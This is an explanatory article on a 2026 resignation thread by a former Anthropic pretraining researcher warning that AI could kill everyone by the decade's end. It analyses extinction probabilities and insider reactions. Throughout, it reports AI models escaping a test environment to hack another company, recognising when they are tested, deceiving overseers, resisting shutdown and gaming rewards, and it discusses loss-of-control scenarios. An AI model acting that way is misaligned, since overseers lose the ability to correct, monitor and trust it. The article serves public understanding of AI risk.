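# Jacob Coxon's 2026 warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade

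## What Jacob Coxon wrote

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. He explained why in seven posts on the social network X. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, ChatGPT maker OpenAI, were racing to build AI far more capable than humans, and that the people building it sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The thread passed 90 million views in under a day.

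Warnings like this were not new. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TIME observed in its interview with Coxon, which The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that many of the best-known researchers to leave AI companies with a public warning had worked on safety. Coxon, unusually, had worked on making the models more capable. Some of his former colleagues shared the thread, as did many people in Washington, who presented it as a sign that the government should act. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz called it "sanctimonious doomer posting".

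Coxon posted the warning as a thread on 8 September. Later accounts sometimes wrongly call it an open letter, date it to October or describe him as a safety researcher. No separate open letter by him from October 2026 has come to light.

### Three years in pretraining

Coxon studied mathematics at Cambridge. He joined OpenAI in July 2023, according to TechSpot, and worked on projects including the model GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, which cites Business Insider. He moved to Anthropic in 2026. TechSpot dates the move to July, but Coxon said in the interview behind Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he joined four months before he quit. His account is more consistent, because Anthropic's staff wait six months for their shares to vest and he said he left two months short of that. So he spent most of his "three years" at OpenAI, and his inside account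 of Anthropic is based on about four months there.

Hardly anyone outside the field had heard of Coxon. He had signed one public statement on the subject, in which more than 1,000 AI researchers asked governments to coordinate on a way to slow AI development if that became necessary. Amodei signed it too. Both signatures are mentioned in Coxon's interview with Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

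Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. The model guesses the next fragment of a document, and an algorithm compares the guess with the actual text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next guess a little better. After enough repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of mathematics, because all of these help with prediction. Researchers on a pretraining team choose the text, the model's design and how to use the computing power. They judge their work mainly by the "loss", a measure of how badly the model predicts.

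Safety researchers look for ways to make a model behave as intended, and they test whether it deceives users or acts differently when there is no sign that it is being monitored. A researcher can be very good at pretraining without ever running such a test.

Coxon also worked on interpretability, which studies a model's internals to explain its behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram, Coxon and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most of the internal connections stay at zero, then searched for the smallest piece of each network (a "circuit") that could still do a given simple task. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. When the team disabled a circuit and left the rest of the network alone, performance on the task collapsed, which suggests they had found the part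 responsible for it. The paper covered only simple behaviours, but Coxon's closing appeal depends on this kind of understanding, and he knew first-hand how much effort even a small case takes.

Coxon's work on pretraining makes him a better source on the pace of AI progress than on whether anyone can control a much more capable system. A pretraining team sees early how much better the next model will be, and he could also hear what his colleagues said in private. He had no comparable access to evidence about control, so on that question his thread is the informed judgement of someone in a neighbouring field.

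### The seven posts

The Indian outlet Mathrubhumi printed the full thread within hours. Coxon opens with his resignation, his three years of pretraining research, and his accusation that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic "is acting responsibly". He writes that both companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. "Self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI does the research that produces a more capable successor, the successor does the same, and the cycle may speed up. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) describes RSI as a hypothetical ability of future AI. Coxon accuses two frontier labs, companies that build the most capable AI models, of deliberately taking the shortest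 route to it.

Next he tells readers not to underestimate the technology. He writes that there will soon be superhuman systems able to "hack anything, revolutionise any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". He adds that everyone has watched progress in each of these areas and that it is not slowing, but he gives no examples. Readers in September 2026 could easily think of examples for the first two. AI agents had broken into real companies' systems that summer, and OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. No equally obvious example comes to mind of AI acquiring power and resources of its own, and a catastrophe would depend most on that ability.

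The line that made the headlines is in the third post, where Coxon writes that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He denies that this is a marketing stunt. If anything, he says, executives and senior researchers tone themselves down for the press "to sound sensible" but admit in private that they are afraid. He adds that no other human activity is as dangerous.

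Coxon gives no probability. Others in the field often state their p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentions figures of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher, all of which are compatible with Coxon's "could".

In the fourth post, Coxon asks why people who truly believe this are still building AI, and he answers separately for each company. He thinks many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he says, understand the stakes well but are stuck in a race. They expect nobody else to act responsibly, so they conclude that they must get there first, despite the risk. This is in slight tension with the previous post, which says "the people building AI" earnestly believe in the danger. If many at OpenAI have not taken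 in the stakes, that description fits only some of the builders, with Anthropic's staff heavily represented among them.

The fifth post is the angriest. Coxon calls it "a hubristic gamble" to accept the race and enter the "endgame", and says nobody should launch such a gamble "from a private company's Slack". Part of his complaint is about who gets to decide. Slack is the chat software Anthropic's employees use to discuss, among other things, how powerful their models have become. Coxon told the Journal that many colleagues now use "endgame" and "crunchtime" for the period leading to self-improving models.

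Coxon also says that trying to "speedrun alignment" should take "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. To speedrun a video game is to finish it as fast as possible, skipping whatever you can. Alignment is a research problem because developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line. Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and replied to the thread in a personal capacity, said that developers can't "program" an AI to behave as they would like. Coxon argues that anyone who rushes to solve alignment needs a very strong reason for not taking more time, though he doesn't say that it is impossible to solve.

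Coxon then writes that he is "optimistic about the potential for coordination", because warning shots have made pacing agreements between American labs more realistic. A warning shot is a limited incident that shows a danger before it causes a catastrophe. His example is the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and hacked another AI company. A pacing agreement is an agreement among AI developers or governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He is more worried about the world as a whole, which he does not feel is on track to prevent a global race. Preventing one, he writes, "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

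Coxon says that the ban "may" be necessary to avoid a worldwide race, but he does not demand it. He does not say who would impose it, how long it would last or how anyone would check that others were complying.

Coxon ends by addressing lab researchers, who do the job he has just left. He says they should think about what the next few years will feel like, and asks whether they want to start "a superintelligent RL run without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He also asks whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to "call for different conditions".

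An RL (reinforcement learning) run is a later stage of training that rewards a model's successful behaviour so that it becomes more frequent. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei described pretraining as feeding the model a mass of data from the internet and reinforcement learning as "a second stage", with companies now scaling up both. Coxon doesn't explain why he names this stage, but a plausible reason is that a reward depends on what a model does, regardless of why it does it. A model that solves a task honestly can collect the same reward as one that has learned to look as if it did. Developers can find the difference later and retrain a weak model, but they might not get the chance with a superintelligent one, so somebody would need to be able to read its "mind" beforehand.

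Fortune (2026) noted that this main call to action is addressed to fellow AI researchers. The thread gives no instructions to the general public, who made up nearly all of its eventual readers. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out that Coxon never calls the safety work at either company fake.

### The first day

The order of events, as far as dated reports fix it:

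- Before posting anything, Coxon gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview, according to Gizmodo.
- On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Pacific time, he posted the thread; the hour comes from the technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. The journalist Andy Revkin copied the text into a newsletter that same evening, as *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026).
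- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) puts the reply on Tuesday night, while The Next Web dates it to the following day.
- On Wednesday 9 September Coxon spoke to Axios, somebody created a Wikipedia article about him, and Ramkumar discussed the story on television in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026).
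- By Thursday 10 September he had also talked to WIRED and CNN. Comic Sands' *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) ran a still of him on CNN's *Anderson Cooper 360* that day.

The TIME interview was part of the same burst of publicity. Anthropic did not immediately comment to the Journal but later told WIRED that it had always acknowledged both the benefits and dangers of more capable AI.

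### What he told reporters

The interviews are longer than the thread and in places more careful. They are also, on one point, a good deal more alarming.

Coxon told the Journal that the industry was on track for many of the most aggressive scenarios, in which "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", meaning the end of 2027. He was talking about loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. He feared that models which improve themselves could advance far enough to refuse commands. Loss of control could come years before the death of everyone, or without it, so the 2027 remark doesn't contradict "by the end of the decade". But it puts the point of no return, if there is one, much earlier than a casual reader of the thread would guess.

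Coxon told TIME that AI escaping human control is "the default trajectory in the next couple of years" unless people act. This is a stronger claim than any in the seven posts, which describe the danger only as something that could happen. He said on CNN that current AI is not yet a threat to civilisation, according to a TMZ report cited in *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026). He was worried about the speed of improvement and the prospect of much more autonomous systems. He told WIRED that colleagues describe the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". His position seems to be that today's models are tolerably safe, that the dangerous ones are perhaps two years away, and that nobody is doing enough in the meantime.

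Coxon told TIME that he left because of two conclusions, rather than any single breakthrough. He had concluded that "it's obvious that things are speeding up" and that "they're not under control". He cited recent announcements by AI labs that they had solved several long-standing problems in mathematics, his own subject, as evidence of the speed. He fears that once AI makes similar progress in AI research, each advance will speed up the next. He pointed to Hugging Face as evidence of the lack of control, and told Axios that models are also getting harder to monitor. He said that models knowing when they are being tested used to be science fiction and is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

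Coxon spoke much more favorably of Anthropic than his statement that "neither company is acting responsibly" suggests. He told the Journal that he had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and that he found its efforts earnest. He told WIRED that it was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he did not think it was cutting corners at present. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors.

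These statements are consistent only if "responsibly" sets a high standard. Coxon told the Journal that no company can responsibly develop AI that outperforms humans across a range of tasks unless governments intervene or the whole industry slows down together. On this view, taking part is irresponsible however careful the company is. His practical worry is also about competition. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", he told Axios, and he named oversight as one of those corners. His evidence is a prediction about incentives, and he acknowledges that he has not seen this happen.

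He also thinks the pressure to race is partly imagined. He told Axios that there is "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" at Anthropic, and that it helps to justify pushing ahead.

Coxon discussed his decision with many colleagues before leaving, and he said most of them agreed that the current course carried serious risks. They stayed on out of something like fatalism. He described to TIME an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people take the race as given and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can. He said staff at OpenAI leaked more, so people there spoke less candidly and the executives' real views were hard to make out. He also thought many more people there had come for the money or had not considered the stakes. His testimony about private fear is therefore strongest for Anthropic, where he heard the open debates but spent the least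 time.

In a television excerpt that Grabien published as *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, he insisted that the builders sincerely want regulation too, and would love an international body to let them go at "a reasonable pace". He was scornful of the setting, telling the Journal it was "kind of insane" that all this happens on the MacBooks of engineers in San Francisco "instead of a bunker in the desert", as with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The comparison partly undermines his case, because although the Manhattan Project was a government effort, which answers his objection to private companies, it was also a secret race against a feared rival.

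Coxon told TIME that he "definitely" regretted his own part, though he added that the world had looked very different three years earlier. Gonzales reports that he remains enthusiastic about what AI could do for biology and medicine. He told WIRED that he might take up independent commentary in the manner of *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI could overtake its makers, or, failing that, join an auditing or transparency body.

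### The argument in steps

Seven posts on X leave a lot unsaid. Coxon asserts some steps of his argument outright, conveys others through a rhetorical question, and leaves at least one for the reader to supply. Written out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Frontier labs will soon have AI systems that surpass humans at hacking, at research and at gaining power and resources.
2. The labs are heading directly for superintelligence that improves itself, so progress will not level off at a safe point.
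3. Nobody understands such a system well enough to be confident of controlling it, and a rushed attempt at alignment is a gamble. Coxon implies this with his question about the RL run and never argues for it.
4. A superintelligence that people cannot control could kill everyone, and this could happen by the end of the decade.
5. The people who build AI sincerely believe premise 4. This supports premise 4 only if they are in a position to know, which is the step Coxon leaves out.
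6. Many of them carry on all the same, because they have not absorbed the stakes or because they expect a less responsible competitor to get there first.
7. Nobody should take a gamble of this size, least of all a private company on its own authority, without extraordinary confidence that there is no better course.
8. There probably is a better course. American labs could agree to slow down together, and a temporary ban on improving model capabilities might hold off a global race.

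Coxon concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI are acting irresponsibly by continuing as they are, and that their researchers should stop treating the race as inevitable and call for different conditions now.

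## What "could kill us all by the end of the decade" claims

Premises 4 and 5 both come from the line that made the headlines, in which Coxon wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This is weaker in several ways than a forecast of extinction by 2030, which is how many people read it. Reporters, supporters and critics often changed the words that make it weaker.

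### Belief and fact

The sentence is about what people believe, so Coxon could be right about his colleagues' fears even if those colleagues are wrong about AI. The computer scientist Cal Newport takes roughly this view in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He reports that the employees think their AI could kill billions of people, then argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) treated the belief as knowledge, as the word "reveals" suggests.

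Frightened private conversations are good evidence that the builders are afraid, but only indirect evidence about AI. The strength of that indirect evidence depends on how likely the builders would be to feel afraid even if the danger weren't real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts with a 2% credence that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. Suppose also that the builders would have a 90% chance of being afraid if this were true and a 60% chance if it were false. By Bayes' rule, learning that they are afraid raises the reader's credence only to about 3%. If the 60% were 10% instead, it would rise to about 16%.

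The builders' fear is weaker evidence of danger if they would easily come to fear a technology that wasn't going to kill anyone. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives reasons for and against trusting their judgement. He grants that many lab insiders bet on AI's progress early and "have been right again and again" about its capabilities. But he says a good record doesn't make their next forecast right, and that people at the labs "operate with a religious energy" that distorts their judgement. The builders' views are also not independent. Agreement among ten colleagues who share a Slack workspace and have read the same scenarios is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers who reached the same conclusion separately.

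"The people building AI" is vague too. It could mean most of them or just a noticeable number, but Coxon's remarks about OpenAI rule out "all". Fortune softened it to "some" in its news report. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher whose reply appears in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), wrote "many researchers", and Lambert thinks it is a substantial group but perhaps not a majority.

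The estimate of more than 10% that soon became associated with the thread was Hubinger's own, not a company forecast, as The Next Web pointed out. He wrote that "we" believe AI could kill all humans, but that "I personally" put the chance above 10%. In a PBS News Hour interview, Ramkumar paraphrased him as saying "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance".

### "Could" and "kill us all"

"Could" has at least three readings, none of which means "will". It can mean that something is not impossible, that a system would have the ability to do it, or that the chance is large enough to act on. On the first reading, Coxon's sentence would be true even at odds of one in a billion, a risk too small for anyone to resign over. Fox's *Special Report* used the second in a post that The Daily Wire reproduced, which said that unless development slows, self-improving AI could be "capable of taking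 over the world" before the decade ends. A system might have that ability and never use it. Coxon talks of gambling and says no other human activity is as dangerous, so he most likely means the third, that the chance is serious.

A headline can also hedge twice. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* literally means that there is a more than 10% chance that extinction is possible, but Hubinger's 10% was for extinction happening.

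The thread contains no number, but Coxon gave one three days later on *TMZ Live*. According to TMZ's paraphrase, he believes there is a 10% chance of human extinction in the next ten years if AI companies don't get things in check. His overall estimate could be lower, because the 10% assumes that they don't. If he thought the companies had a 50% chance of getting things in check, and that this would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 5%.

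"Kill us all" is the least ambiguous part of the sentence, but much of the discussion around it was about something broader. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" in p(doom) means literal extinction to some people, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Two people who agree on how likely every possible future is can therefore give very different p(doom)s if only one of them counts a world in which humans survive but no longer decide anything. Lambert calls this a major problem in AI safety discussions, and credits Hubinger with at least being clear. Lambert himself considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thinks AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, are worth debating.

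Insiders distinguish between loss of control and extinction in their statements. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, wrote that he expects people to lose control permanently of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment. If that happens, he added, "most people could die". Axios quotes both remarks. He expects the loss of control but describes the deaths only as possible, and he refers to most people rather than everyone.

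Coxon's figures imply a similar gap. If the "default trajectory" he described to TIME means that AI will more likely than not escape human control unless people act, and the chance of extinction if they don't is 10%, then his figures imply a less than one-in-five chance that a loss of control would kill everyone by 2036. He may never have worked this out, and one of the two figures is a paraphrase of a television chat.

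### Two deadlines

Coxon's deadline is the end of the decade. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* took this to mean before 2030. The blog post Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) took it to mean 2030, adding "but hopefully I'm wrong". Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to September 2036. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* noticed the difference, but many others ran the two together:

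- Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, quotes Coxon correctly in the article, but the headline gives him Hubinger's time limit.
- Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, does the reverse, quoting Hubinger correctly and then moving his 10% to 2030.
- The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) makes the same move in its headline.

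To compare the two claims, somebody has to decide how the risk is spread over the ten years. The simplest assumption is a constant yearly rate. If *h* is the chance of extinction in any one year, given that people have survived until then, a 10% risk over ten years means that

(1 − *h*)^10 = 0.9, so *h* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%.

Hubinger's post came about 4.3 years before the end of 2030. Assuming a constant risk of 10% per ten years, the chance of extinction by then is 1 − 0.9^0.43, or about 4.4%. If the decade ends with 2029, the chance is about 3.4%.

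At a constant rate, the risk this autumn would be the same as in the autumn of 2030, but Hubinger doesn't think the risk is constant. In a follow-up that NDTV quotes, he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which was "happening faster than we thought". Someone with that view should put little risk on the next few months and a lot on the years just after such a system arrives. If three quarters of the ten-year risk falls before 2031, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 is 7.5%. Someone who expects superintelligence only in the mid-2030s should go below the 4.4% that a constant rate gives.

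The two assumptions also imply different risks after 2030. If humanity survives to the start of 2031, someone who put three quarters of the risk before then should put the chance of extinction in the rest of Hubinger's ten years at 2.7%, compared with 5.8% under a constant rate.

Hubinger said "more than" 10%, so his numbers would be somewhat higher than all of these. But if 10% is about right, Coxon's headline claim amounts to a chance of between 1 in 23 and 1 in 13 by the end of 2030. In that case, The Irish Times's figure of almost 90% for the odds of humans still existing by 2030 was too low. Some estimates can't be converted. For example, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, with no deadline.

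### What kind of number this is

Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly a person believes something. It means roughly that he finds extinction by 2036 at least as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Nobody can estimate the chance of AI extinction by counting cases, the way an engineer can estimate that a type of valve fails three times in every thousand uses. Other people can check the engineer's figure by testing more valves, which also makes it more precise.

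A personal probability isn't arbitrary. A person's probabilities should be consistent, so nobody should give 15% to extinction by 2030 but only 10% to extinction by 2036. They should also change in response to evidence. But two sensible people with the same information can start with different probabilities, and they won't be able to find out by experiment who was right.

Researchers can partly test ordinary forecasters by checking their calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about a tenth of the days for which they gave a 10% chance of rain. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecast. If it doesn't happen by 2036, we will learn little about who was right. A forecaster who said 10% gave survival a 90% chance, and one who said practically zero gave it nearly 100%, so survival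 would lower the odds that the first was right, relative to the second, by only about 10%. Researchers can check the same forecasters on nearer questions, such as when AI will reach a certain level in mathematics or hacking. The record would show whether they are good at forecasting capabilities, which is a different skill from forecasting what a superintelligence would do.

A single figure also doesn't show how someone arrived at it. One person might say 10% after multiplying the probabilities of a long chain of uncertain steps. Another might say 10% because they see a 90% chance that alignment is easy and a 10% chance that it is hopeless. The second person could change their mind completely after one good experiment. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans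 several orders of magnitude.

### The aeroplane comparison

Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. In a lab, Axios explained, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

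The comparison is right about tolerable risk. People expect the maker of a dangerous product to show that it is safe before selling it, so uncertainty counts against the maker. A vague 10% is no more reassuring than a precise one, and if the true figure were 1%, regulators still wouldn't let the plane fly. Axios was careful to apply the comparison to the next generation of aircraft, which fits Hubinger's view that present models carry little risk. The Catalan newspaper Ara was less careful and had the pilot of your own plane announce the 10%. A flight lasts a few hours, whereas Hubinger's 10% covers ten years, which at a constant rate is about 1 in 35,000 per day.

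The analogy fails in other ways too. Boeing's number would come from tests and the record of earlier aircraft, so passengers would have much better reason to believe it. A passenger who refuses to board loses only a trip, while refusing to build superintelligence could mean giving up large benefits, in medicine for example, and one company's refusal wouldn't stop the others. These differences make the AI case less clear-cut than the plane. But the analogy is also too kind to the labs, because an AI catastrophe would kill billions of people who never agreed to the risk, and nobody could learn from an extinction as the aviation industry learns from its crashes.

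### Whether to give a number at all

Many critics thought Hubinger should not have shared his figure. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that a probability implies expertise and evidence, and that neither exists for AI extinction. Epidemiologists arguing about COVID could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, but AI extinction has "nothing comparable", so the public mistakes a hunch for an expert estimate. Gold objects only to the made-up numbers in warnings. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, similarly mocks making up a number when there are too many considerations to keep in one's head. Even Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

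Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the objection to governments in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that evidence about existential risks may arrive too late to be useful. But governments have to set priorities, and they don't spend much effort on the risk of an alien invasion. If an unreliable number is enough to make a danger a top priority, anyone can make any danger a top priority.

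The usual reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. The Irish Times asked whether it was worth paying into a pension, and anyone who pays in is betting that they will live to collect it. If the risk of AI extinction is a constant 1.05% a year, a 35-year-old has about a 73% chance of reaching 65 before it happens, ignoring other causes of death. That lowers the value of the pension about as much as an extra 1% annual fee would, which is not enough reason to stop saving.

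Public decisions work the same way. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a temporary ban on improving AI would cause five million deaths by delaying medicines but would halve the risk of extinction. Counting only people alive today, the ban would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if the risk was above about 0.12%. Anyone who accepted these numbers but opposed the ban on those grounds would be acting as if the risk was lower.

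In this example, risks of 10% and 1% lead to the same decision because both are far above the threshold, but a risk of 0.01% falls below it. A rough number can therefore be useful even when its second digit means nothing. The word "could" is no substitute because it covers all three figures. Gold is right, though, that a listener can easily mistake such a number for a measurement. The reply shows that nobody can avoid acting on some probability, but it gives no reason to prefer Hubinger's 10% to Lambert's "so low it isn't worth discussing".

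## Whether the people building AI believe it

Coxon's most quoted sentence is about what other people think, so it is easier to check than most claims in this debate, such as whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, which nobody can yet observe. Anyone could ask the staff of Anthropic and OpenAI whether they fear that it might, and several of them gave their views unprompted.

### The insiders who spoke up

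In the days after the thread, at least eight named people who worked or had worked at frontier labs backed part of it or voiced much the same fear. Axios printed the posts by Hubinger and Marks, Zeteo collected several more, and Lichtenberg (2026) quoted Joe Benton in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

| Who | Position at the time | What they asserted | Own probability of extinction |
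|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic, leads alignment science | "We" believe AI could kill all humans, and Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Above 10% within a decade |
| Samuel Marks | Anthropic, leads scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work is too hard for people to check unaided) | AI developers believe it could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and senior staff worry more | None given |
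| Joe Benton | Anthropic, safety researcher | Coxon's account is "broadly accurate" | None given |
| Anna Wang | Anthropic, technical staff, formerly Google DeepMind | Coxon's view is common among Wang's peers, and no viable scientific plan exists for self-improving AI | None given |
| Drake Thomas | Anthropic, technical staff | He is scared, and the fear is not marketing | None given |
| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI, technical staff | AI could go badly in several ways, and humanity will need luck to avoid them all | Says he doesn't know |
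| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June 2026 | Many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone | None given |
| Paul Christiano | New member of OpenAI's board, formerly its head of alignment | Without more robust alignment, people will lose control of superintelligence, and most could then die | None given |

Five of the eight were Anthropic employees. At least five worked or had worked on safety, so they are an odd group to represent "the people building AI". People often go into safety research because they already think AI is dangerous, so fear is much less surprising among them than it would be on a pretraining team.

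Only Hubinger gave a number. Wolfe called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying" but wrote that he did not know his probability of "literal extinction". Thomas wrote that he would give up his equity for "a 1% higher chance we make it out of this situation alive". If he meant one percentage point, he must think the risk is at least 1%, since it could not otherwise fall by that much. That minimum is far below Hubinger's figure, though Thomas may well privately agree with Hubinger.

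Coxon's deadline got less support than his fear that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger quoted the post that contained the deadline and wrote that "Jacob is correct here", but his own estimate was for ten years. Marks came closest to supporting the deadline. He described what AI developers believe about extinction, then added in a separate sentence that it "could happen in the next few years", apparently as his own view. The Washington Times (2026) ran the two sentences together, which made it seem that AI developers in general believed extinction could come that soon. Wang, Thomas and Turner gave no date.

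The eight may not all have had the same catastrophe in mind either. GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not explain how AI would wipe people out. Axios lists several scenarios that people in the field group together as "doom", including terrorists using AI to design a biological weapon and autonomous systems deceiving their overseers and resisting shutdown. A researcher who fears only the terrorists could agree with Coxon that AI might kill everyone but disagree about how.

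Hubinger's "we" caused some confusion because it could mean his team, his colleagues in general or AI researchers. In its summary of *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*, The Information reported him as warning that "his company believes" AI could kill all humans within a decade, but the ten-year estimate was his own.

The insiders also agreed with only part of the thread. Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees had confirmed "some of" Coxon's assertions. Hubinger endorsed Coxon's claim about what people building AI believe, but he also wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that neither company is acting responsibly. Someone can share Coxon's fear and still think that Anthropic should continue its work.

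### What the executives had said

Coxon claimed that executives sound calmer in public than in private. Only their public statements are on record, and those were already alarming. A few days before the thread, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a blog post that "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. Sam Altman said the same month that managing the risks "is something that could go very wrong". The Washington Times quotes both. Neither man mentioned extinction in those remarks, but both statements are useful evidence because Coxon's thread can't have prompted them.

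The figure that reporters most often attach to an executive is Dario Amodei's 25%. In September 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which according to The Washington Times included severe job disruption and dangerous misuse as well as a loss of human control, so it isn't an estimate of extinction. Someone could reach 25% by giving 15% to misuse, 8% to economic upheaval and 2% to loss of control, or by giving 20% to extinction alone and the rest to other harms. Readers can tell from the figure that Amodei is very worried, but not whether he agrees with Hubinger.

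Amodei responded to Coxon in friendly terms. paddo quotes him as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and concludes that the two men never disagreed about the facts, but the remark doesn't show that. Amodei could agree that the danger is real and that governments should act, while thinking extinction by 2030 far less likely than Coxon does.

Other well-known estimates are closer to Hubinger's. Elon Musk, who also runs an AI developer, has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios. Geoffrey Hinton told *BBC Newsnight* the day after the thread that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the risk of extinction, but he had left Google in 2023 and was no longer building AI for a company.

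Earlier departures are also evidence that people inside the labs were worried before September 2026, though some are weaker evidence of fear of extinction than the comparison with Coxon suggests. Lichtenberg describes Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 as "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the sentence he quotes, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", is about priorities. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warned that "the world is in peril", which could refer to almost any danger. The employees' letter of July 2026, with more than 1,100 signatures, asked for tools to pace AI development, and people could have signed it for many reasons other than fear of extinction.

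Marks's remark that senior employees tend to be more concerned fits Coxon's account of frightened executives. If it is true, there are at least two possible explanations. Senior people see more unreleased models and internal results, so their fear may come from evidence that others lack. Or they may have been afraid before they joined. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 largely out of concern about safety, and its early employees were probably more worried about AI than the engineers it hired after it became large and rich. Senior employees would then be more afraid even if they had learned nothing frightening at work. Only the first explanation would give outsiders a new reason to worry, and Marks's post doesn't show which is right.

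### Who speaks and who stays quiet

The eight people who posted are a tiny fraction of frontier lab staff, and they selected themselves by posting, which can make a minority view look almost unanimous.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of a lab's 2,000 researchers share Coxon's belief. If ten of them post in support and only one of the other researchers posts to disagree, a reader who treated the posts as a poll would conclude that about 90% of the lab agreed with him, when the true figure is 25%.

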